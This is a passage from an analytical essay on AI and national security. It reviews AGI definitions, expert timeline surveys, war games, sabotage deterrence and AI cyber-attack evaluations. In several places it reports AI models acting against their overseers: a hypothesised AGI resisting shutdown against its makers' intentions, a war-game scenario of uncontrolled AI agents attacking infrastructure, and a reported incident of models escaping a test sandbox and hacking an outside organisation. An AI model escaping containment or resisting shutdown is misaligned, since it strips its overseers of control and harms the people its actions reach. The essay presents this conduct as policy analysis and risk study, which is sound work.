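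Researchers soon shortened their forecast for when AI could write a best-seller. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in a much larger survey in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Writing a best-seller is not on their list of tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The date for an even chance had therefore moved from 2049 to about 2033 at the latest. The new survey covered six publication venues instead of the two in earlier rounds, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

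The survey asked when the task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to. The best-seller list alone can't show whether that is true. A machine might write a good enough novel that sells few copies because no publisher promoted it, or a poor one that sells well because a famous person's name is on the cover.

### Cyber operations

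Cyber operations are a harder test of the narrow focus because AI's skill at them came from general-purpose models. In his 2018 article, Horowitz discusses hacking as a way to steal algorithms and as a danger to military AI, but his main examples of possible military uses of AI do not include breaking into computer networks. Others who studied near-term uses did better. CNAS, for example, gave cybersecurity its own heading that year.

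AISI tests this skill with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had the same total of nine successes, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time, so the improvement from April to May is only suggestive. The more important result is that any general-purpose model could finish the attack at all.

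The number of steps helps to explain how such an ability can seem to appear suddenly. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the whole attack only about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it does so 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it does so 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, since a model can retry or find another route, but small improvements on individual steps can still make a complete attack much more likely, and someone who tested the steps one at a time would see only the small improvements.

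A simulated network is easier to attack than a real one whose owners are watching for intruders, so these results do not show that the model could defeat a well-defended target. OpenAI made a stronger claim on 1 September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's safety framework, that level roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI assigned the label itself and has some interest in seeming to lead the field. But it must also adopt costly safeguards for a model at that level, so the label is unlikely to be mere advertising.

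Anthropic and OpenAI had both built general-purpose models, and a model that reads code well enough to repair a program can also find the flaws an intruder would use. An intelligence service that looked only for a rival's cyberwarfare programmes would have missed this capability, because it was inside a product that people use to write emails and fix spreadsheets. The narrow focus failed here in a way that matters for the future, because it directed attention to systems with a military purpose instead of to how capable the general models were becoming.

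Horowitz's adoption theory holds up better, although he did not apply it to AI in cyber operations. Companies want software that finds flaws in their own systems, so the military capability has a close commercial counterpart, and armed forces that already have cyber units would not need to reorganise much. Under the theory, such a capability would spread quickly and give little lasting advantage, which is consistent with AISI's lag of four to seven months.

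### What Horowitz kept and changed

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) asks whether AI will make nuclear powers more likely to go to war by accident or feel pressure to strike first. He still leaves AGI out and studies algorithms "designed to complete a specific task". He still thinks that organisations matter more than machines, and calls leadership in technology "less than half the battle" for military power.

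Trust is one new element. Horowitz argues that people tend to expect too much of a new technology, then too little, and only later about the right amount. In the first stage, they may stop checking the machine. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly decided in 1983 that a computer warning of an American nuclear attack was false. An officer who trusted the software more might have reported the attack as real. In the second stage, armed forces may reject something that works, as Union generals did with repeating rifles in the American Civil War.

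Horowitz also considers a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He expects states that feel secure to take fewer risks with AI, and suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate than the United States. In 2018 he mainly asked which armed forces could afford and absorb a technology, but he now also asks which would be frightened enough to use it before it is reliable.

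His definitions have become harder to apply. He no longer ties AGI to superintelligence, and describes it as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. The model that Mollick tested arguably comes close to that already. The article also opens with the risks of bringing large language models into nuclear systems, but these models are not designed for one specific task, so they can count as narrow only if their use is narrow.

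Horowitz says the world is "very early in the age of artificial intelligence", especially for large-scale military applications, and that researchers lack the evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. His caution is fair for nuclear forces, but less so for drones and target recognition.

Some of his reassuring conclusions depend on how fast AI improves. He doubts, for example, that AI will soon let one country destroy another's mobile missile launchers in a surprise attack, because the launchers can move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that these risks would grow if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, advanced faster than most experts assume.

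Horowitz again cites the 2016 survey as evidence of what experts assume, here about mathematical research. He says the average respondent expected AI to manage it in about 45 years, with responses ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. That range, too, looks like the 25% and 75% points of the averaged forecast, not the spread of individual answers. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for publishable theorems had already fallen to 22 years, and the forecast for solving a famous open problem, such as one with a $1 million prize, was 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge and Claude announced a proof, is one of those problems. Because a mathematician took part, the proof may not meet the survey's standard of a machine working alone, even if it is correct. It is still a strong reason to doubt that the 2016 forecasts describe what experts assume now.

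## What changes when analysts plan for AGI or transformative AI?

Most work on narrow AI starts with software that exists, or nearly does, and examines which armed forces will adopt it. Work on AGI has to start with an assumption. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), for example, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how that would affect competition between the United States and China, without taking a position on whether or when anyone will build it. Weisiger took the same approach.

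When analysts plan for AGI or transformative AI, their conclusions depend heavily on what sort of machine they assume, and their stated definitions do little to specify it. CNAS defines AGI as AI that can match people at many different kinds of task, which, read literally, describes the best models of 2026 fairly well. Yet CNAS treats AGI as still to come, so it must have a more capable machine in mind than its definition requires.

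### Five problems, and how many of them need AGI

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a list of dangers to plan for. Jim Mitre runs RAND's division on global and emerging risks, and his testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. He saw five problems:

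- AGI might suddenly give its first owner a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack so effective that the victim could not strike back.
- As armed forces adopted it widely, AGI might shift the balance of power, for instance by changing the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
- It might coach people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
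- The pursuit of AGI might make states so nervous that they build up their arsenals or attack first.

Several of these problems could arise without AGI. A program that knew only virology could coach a novice in making a pathogen, and one that could only break into networks could deliver the crippling first strike. Whether an AI resists its owners depends more on its autonomy than on the breadth of its knowledge. An arms race could begin even if none of these systems existed because, as Mitre points out, governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology.

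AGI adds the possibility that all five problems arrive together, when remedies for one may aggravate another. Mitre stressed this difficulty, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that rushed to get the wonder weapon first would make its rivals more nervous. If it shared a powerful model with its allies so that they could all adapt, it would give thieves and amateurs more chances to obtain one.

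### Turning AGI into power

CNAS argues that a state would benefit from AGI only if it could apply it to specific valuable tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. It proposes five ways AGI might change the balance between the two powers: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects that follow from the other four. A state could lose power through some of these, for example if it built AGI first and then lost control of it.

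CNAS divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to developing it, only one has it, and both have it. The appropriate actions depend on the phase. For instance, CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which would be useful only before China had succeeded. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

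This scheme works best if everyone can see which phase they are in, and CNAS concedes that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". The dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that they are right to worry. If Washington thought both countries were still years from AGI while Beijing had concluded that an American company was about to reach it, each would act sensibly for the phase it believed it was in. Washington would see no reason to reassure anyone, and Beijing would be considering what it saw as its last chance to act.

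The scheme also depends on China wanting AGI, and CNAS found the evidence mixed. It considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a messy combination of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The companies' interest in the idea doesn't make it false, but an American plan that assumes China is sprinting to AGI could help cause China to do so.

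Who gains from AGI also depends on how many developers build it and who controls its development. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures, three of which geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises. In "The New '90s", a few centralised projects build AGI and the United States gains, with others trailing. In "Cold War 2", many developers build it and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunctions so badly that the world stops developing AGI.

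### Sabotage as a trap and as a deterrent

Analysts who assume that AGI would be a great prize have to consider what rivals would do to stop each other from getting it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated.

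Some invented payoffs show how this works. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Root's model, mutual cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. A game with the following illustrative payoffs has the same structure. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 2, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

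Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the situation worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since repetition can help players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. It probably fails here because a side with a decisive weapon need not fear later punishment.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, proliferation or an AI that escapes control. In the invented game, suppose that both sides lose 2 points if either commits sabotage, because sabotage makes the race more reckless. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings only 2 points, less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a rival that sabotages, however, sabotaging brings 0 and cooperating brings −1. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and each side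 will cooperate only if it is fairly sure that the other will. Arms-control inspectors could help provide that assurance, whereas in the original game they would only have confirmed that both sides were cheating.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which is about superintelligence rather than AGI, proposes a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear balance, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project before it can succeed, perhaps by secretly interfering with the training of a model or by physically damaging a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will create stability by deterring states from making such a bid.

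Whether that would work depends on the size of the prize. Suppose a state would gain *B* if its bid succeeded and lose *C* if its rivals sabotaged it. It should hold back only if the probability of sabotage, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*)

If the gain equals the loss, rivals need a better than 50% chance of stopping the project. If superintelligence is worth ten times the loss, they need about 91%. The threat has to be more dependable when the technology is more decisive, but rivals would also have more reason to carry it out and to accept the risk of retaliation.

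RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM, the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, useful and thought-provoking but argues that its basic threat isn't credible, because neither country can carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. Writing for AI Frontiers in 2025, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object more broadly to putting AI in a nuclear framework, which they think inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

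Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can survive whatever happens on the way to AGI. They consider it dangerous to believe that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. Their plan is useful even if the belief is wrong, whereas MAIM has much less to offer if superintelligence turns out to be unimportant or impossible.

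### What happened when people played it out

Games with human players can include companies, elections and misunderstandings, which a model with two players and two choices leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about the race to build *radically* transformative AI, the kind whose effects would rival those of the industrial revolution.

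In the game, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the consequences. The game's "technology tree" has two routes to radically transformative AI at the top. One is AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, and the other is a large collection of AI services with no single general agent.

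Spying was widespread among players, and theft of a trained model or secret algorithm was one of the most common events. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Several teams frequently reached radically transformative AI on the same final turn, so no single team won. When one bloc pulled ahead, the other often used military force to keep it from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required players to coordinate, but hurried agreements near the end tended to break down, sometimes within minutes. Even with an agreement in place, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe.

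Playing the game shows how such a crisis might unfold, but it is weak evidence about how likely one is. Governments lagged behind companies in most games, for instance, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the analysis depended on memory. The players were also unusual, since at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI.

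The game's facilitators themselves became much more worried that fear of losing an AI race could cause a war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. That is a political judgement, which AI experts have no special authority to make, but it makes sense in a game where the race itself destroys so many players.

### Advice that depended on a definition

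RAND uses its *Infinite Potential* exercises to study how American officials might react to a sudden AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which ten to sixteen people respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In many runs they play senior members of the National Security Council, who must recommend a response to the president. Halfway through, new information arrives, and the situation usually gets worse. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours.

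*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the government for support. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI.

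Two officials could agree on every fact in an intelligence report and still give the president opposite advice because they understand "AGI" differently. One might take it to mean an office assistant as capable as a person. She would ask how quickly ministries and firms could put it to work, and could leave the matter to the usual committees. The other might take it to mean a machine that rapidly improves itself and secures a permanent lead, and he would think the country had only weeks to act.

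Participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, including ones that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China. Participants who played down threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who took such threats seriously would give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

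So a company could influence national policy through its choice of words. In the scenario, the company that announces AGI also asks for help, and participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly itself. The exercises show that when a briefing uses "AGI" without defining it, readers may plan for different events. They can't establish which definition is right or what officials would do under real pressure.

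In a second scenario, "Robot Insurgency", the definition of AGI made little difference to how players responded. A cyber attack on vehicles, robots and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues report on, the preferred response depended on the suspected culprit. Players would treat a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepare to defend Taiwan. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they would need China's help immediately to stop the spread, and they could hardly do both.

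### Who gains from moving first?

The people in "Two Moonshots" who expected a large first-mover advantage were making an assumption about what happens *after* the invention. A simple comparison separates that assumption from the category of AI. Suppose one state builds a system *L* months before its rival. The inventor then needs *A*₁ months to put it to effective use, and the rival, once it has the system, needs *A*₂. The inventor benefits first only if

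*L* + *A*₂ > *A*₁

The following cases use invented numbers and give the inventor the same six-month lead each time.

| System | Inventor needs (*A*₁) | Rival needs (*A*₂) | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI that sorts drone video | 12 months | 3 months | The rival, by 3 months |
| AGI that requires a reorganised armed force | 36 months | 24 months | The rival, by 6 months |
| AGI that can take over staff jobs as they are | 3 months | 3 months | The inventor, by 6 months |
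| AGI that can immediately disable the rival's networks | 0 months | 24 months | The inventor, by 30 months or for good |

AGI appears in three rows of the table, with a different outcome in each. In the second row, it behaves like the technologies in Horowitz's theory, where who benefits depends on how well organisations can adapt. In the third, the inventor wins because a machine that can do a person's job might fit into an existing office without much reorganisation. That advantage lasts only six months. To keep it longer, the inventor must use its lead to stop the rival from catching up, as in the last row.

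*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, assumes something like the last row when it claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. It contrasts superintelligence with stealth or hypersonic missiles, where a country can fall behind without upsetting the overall military balance. A narrow program that could disable an enemy's networks overnight would belong in the same row, and calling a system AGI doesn't establish that it would let its owner block a rival before the rival can respond, which is the condition for belonging there.

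If transformative AI means explosive growth, the leader's advantage depends on how long the rival takes to follow. Suppose two equal economies grow at 3% a year until one of them moves to 30%. If the other makes the same jump six months later, it will remain about 11% smaller, a minor disadvantage. After a delay of two years, the leader's economy will be nearly 60% larger than the follower's. The delay is measured from when growth accelerates, which may be long after the invention and may happen first in another country. A state that invented transformative AI but was slow to use it could therefore end up as the follower.

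### The case against making AGI the goal

Critics of AGI as a national goal think the second row of the table is far more realistic than the last. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that a policy of reaching AGI first makes little sense because nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it. It compares AI to the combustion engine, whose modern version was built by a German, Nicholas Otto, in 1876. Companies in many countries profited from cars, and Ford led the early market because it was good at production. The essay recommends training civil servants to use AI, modernising government computers and data, and giving universities more computing power. It warns that the United States could build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that make better use of them.

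Part of the essay's evidence is now out of date. It was written just after the release of GPT-5, which it describes as a normal advance, and it says that leading models still reasoned shallowly and generalised poorly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games have since weakened the case that general AI was not getting much closer. The argument about adoption still holds, because it would apply to a very good model as much as to a mediocre one.

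CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a short commentary from the think tank that later published the study of superpowers, praises the White House for leaving "AGI" out of its AI Action Plan. It calls AGI an arbitrary label that may matter to the industry but doesn't help a government decide how to deploy AI. The complaint about the word is fair, but if officials stop discussing AGI, they may also stop discussing loss of control and surprise attacks, which are real questions whatever term is used.

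In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains the most from general-purpose technologies is the one that spreads them through its whole economy. He thinks this matters more to a country's rise than dominating the newest industries, which one common theory emphasizes. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it could spread new machinery through many industries and train large numbers of ordinary engineers. On this view, national power depends more on having thousands of competent people in ordinary firms than on having a few exceptional laboratories.

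Recent market evidence is consistent with Ding's emphasis. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that a batch of Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If nearly everyone can buy a good model cheaply, the advantage goes to whoever uses it best. However, models with similar benchmark scores may differ more on difficult work, and a ministry planning a cyber operation might be willing to pay ten times as much for the better model.

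It is less clear which country the adoption argument favours. The essay on the AGI delusion says China may already be ahead in using robots and notes its plan to spread AI through its industries by 2027. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than its record of invention suggests. An official can therefore accept that adoption decides national power and still not know whether the United States is ahead.

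Ding's history also depends on people having to do the work of adapting to a new technology, a condition AGI might remove. Electricity and machine tools spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. If AGI could redesign the factories and do the work of the newly trained engineers, adoption might be much faster than it was for any technology in his book. AGI would still need electricity, chips, legal permission and managers willing to trust it. Those could easily take years, and history is the best available guide to how many. But Ding's theory can't rule out much faster adoption, because it is based on machines that people had to learn to operate, and AGI might largely operate itself.

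Some people who study AGI already accept much of this criticism. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre reject the idea of a single sprint to AGI and describe at least five races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* recounts that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, later co-wrote a newspaper article against obsessing over AGI. These positions are compatible, because a person can think superintelligence would be dangerous enough to need a deterrence policy and still think it a poor organising goal for a country's whole AI programme.

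### Preparing without making AGI the goal

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argued in 2025 that governments should prepare for severe AI crises even though nobody can say how likely they are. The critics mainly object to governments spending money to reach AGI first. Preparing for AGI, including AGI that somebody else builds, is a different policy and costs much less. Even the Foreign Affairs essay says that officials should not stop thinking about AGI.

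Smith and colleagues argue for preparing because officials in a crisis can use only the plans and equipment they already have. They expect US policy on AGI to develop through a series of crises, rather than mainly through laws passed in advance, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain. Players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted secure communications, backup systems for power and water, and a way to switch off particular machines without switching off everything. They also looked for measures that would help regardless of who had launched the attack, such as strengthening cyber defences. All of these would be worth having against a human enemy, so the case for them doesn't depend on AGI being likely.

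Part of the scenario has since become less far-fetched. According to a later CNAS commentary, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated testing environment, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking into another organisation. The incident shows that officials may need to analyse an AI agent's behaviour quickly, which was one of the abilities players had found missing a year earlier. It was far smaller than the attack in the exercise, however, and doesn't show that AGI is near.

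Mitre also wants plans for a loss of control and for a technological surprise that puts China ahead. He wants armed forces to experiment with current models now, which advocates of adoption would support. In Europe, RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* proposes that the EU commission an independent report on AGI, ideally within six months. Such a report would cost little, so it would be a sensible precaution even for a government that thinks AGI will probably take decades.

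Other preparations carry risks. If Beijing learned that Washington was rehearsing how to stop a Chinese AGI project, or how to steal the result, it might reasonably hide its work and speed it up. Preparing for Mitre's first problem would then have made his fifth worse. Backup power systems alarm nobody, so a government unsure about AGI can build them first. It needs much stronger evidence before it prepares to attack a data centre, and it should pursue talks in the meantime. CNAS recommends channels for discussing AI with both allies and China, and notes that the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set one up after discussing AI in May 2026.

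## How far does a forecast date depend on the definition?

How urgently a government should prepare for advanced AI depends partly on how soon it will arrive. Recent surveys and forecasting websites have given dates from 2028 to 2116 for a 50% chance of something like AGI. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the questions.

### Two questions in one survey

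The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others one about full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues published the final analysis in October 2025.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same for all occupations: for each one, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers" |
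| Stated assumption | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions about jobs beforehand | None | When machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and a job the respondent expected to be among the last |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Both groups were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

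The 69-year gap is odd because the two questions describe nearly the same event. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded. If unusually optimistic researchers were more likely to respond, both dates could be too early. But this would not easily explain the gap between the dates, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should not have differed systematically.

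Grace and colleagues do not know what does explain it, but suggest several possibilities. Respondents asked about full automation did not have to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so they may have allowed for wars or other disasters. They had also just thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated last, which was most often in computing or mathematics, fields close to their own. Or they may have considered when employers would actually replace people, despite being told not to.

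The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast put full automation 122 years away and HLMI 45 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for full automation moved more than 25 years later, so an analyst following only one of the questions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The wording matters much less for the dates given a 10% chance, where the gap is ten years rather than 69. A defence ministry that plans for unlikely but serious events should care more about these dates, and under either wording they fall within the service life of equipment it is buying now.

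Another result from the survey suggests that 2047 is closer to what researchers believe. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending each person's answer at a constant rate gives a median of 19 more years to human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This check is rough because it ignores any acceleration, and the slowest area could take much longer than the typical one.

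AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. In the published figures, the chance of HLMI is 50% by 2047. The chance of full automation is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so by 2047 it must lie between those two values. Averaging the two forecasts with equal weight would therefore give a chance of roughly 30% to 50% by 2047, and the average would reach 50% somewhere between 2047 and 2116. A range of years is less satisfying than a single year, but it represents the researchers' answers more fairly.

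### One label with two definitions

Readers can easily lose track of which question produced a date. The summary of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues defines HLMI as machines that outperform people at every task, which is close to the 2023 survey's wording. The report's chapter on definitions instead uses wording from a 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which HLMI can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". When the report discusses the 69-year gap, it attaches this older wording to the 2023 survey.

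The mistake makes the 69-year gap look sensible, because a machine that matches a typical person in most professions could easily arrive decades before one that beats people in all of them. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 weren't comparing those two machines. The RAND report also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to think about feasibility. A reader of the report could reasonably conclude that the gap is the time society takes to adopt a machine that already works, which the survey did not measure.

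### Asking for a year or for a probability

As in 2016, AI Impacts also varied the form of each question, asking half the respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. The group asked for years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. The group asked for probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, because Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question produces more accurate answers. Although both groups were given the same definition, their dates differed by 17 years, which is much less than the 69-year gap but still a long time in defence planning.

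Even the later figure was shorter than the 37 years researchers gave on average in 2022, so the form of the question cannot explain the whole shift between those surveys.

The method of combining answers also affects the date. Grace and colleagues average everyone's probability curves and record an answer of "never" as 100 million years. If a tenth of respondents said never, the average could not rise above 90% in any period that matters, however certain everyone else was. Taking the median respondent's probability in each year would reduce the effect of such answers. AI Impacts rates the numerical effect of switching to medians as high, but has very low confidence that this would be an improvement.

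### When the threshold really changes

Definitions can also change a date for good reason, because some thresholds are harder to reach than others. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several levels of automation. They distinguished a collection of AI systems that could together do the work from a single, broadly capable system. The table gives the median number of years respondents expected to wait.

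| Share of paid human tasks AI could do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, many systems together | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90%, many systems together | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90%, one broad system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 99%, many systems together | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 99%, one broad system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

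In the same survey, researchers gave median dates of 2028 for AI that could do half of all paid tasks and 2068 for AI that could do 99% of them. A newspaper could report either as the date when experts expect AI to transform work. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks added as many years to the forecast as reaching 90% did, which suggests that respondents expected the last few tasks to be the hardest.

Requiring one general system added only 7.5 years to the forecast at the 90% level and nothing at the 99% level. The share of work affected these respondents' forecasts more than whether a single system did it. Strategists who argue over whether AI will be narrow or general may therefore be focusing on the less important variable for timing.

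These answers are more consistent than those on HLMI and full automation, but the survey's layout probably helped. Respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order, so they could see that 99% was harder than 90% and adjust their answers. The two groups in the AI Impacts survey could not make this kind of comparison.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

AI Impacts has since run a fourth survey. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports an even chance of HLMI by 2042, based on answers collected in December 2024, and describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

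The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a regular panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. FRI's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

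That condition makes the date look earlier. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which must happen after 2050. An analyst who compares FRI's 2050 with the 2047 date for HLMI is therefore comparing a 40% chance with a 50% one.

In July 2026, the combined forecasts of users on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question lists the tests that a single system must pass.

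To count as weakly general AI, a system has to pass as human in a typed conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns with at least 90% accuracy, match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT papers, which could disqualify a model that has read much of the internet. To count as general AI, a system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

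| Forecast | What has to happen | Date for an even chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | HLMI becomes feasible | 2042 | December 2024 |
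| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | October 2023 |
| FRI superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| FRI experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | October 2023 |

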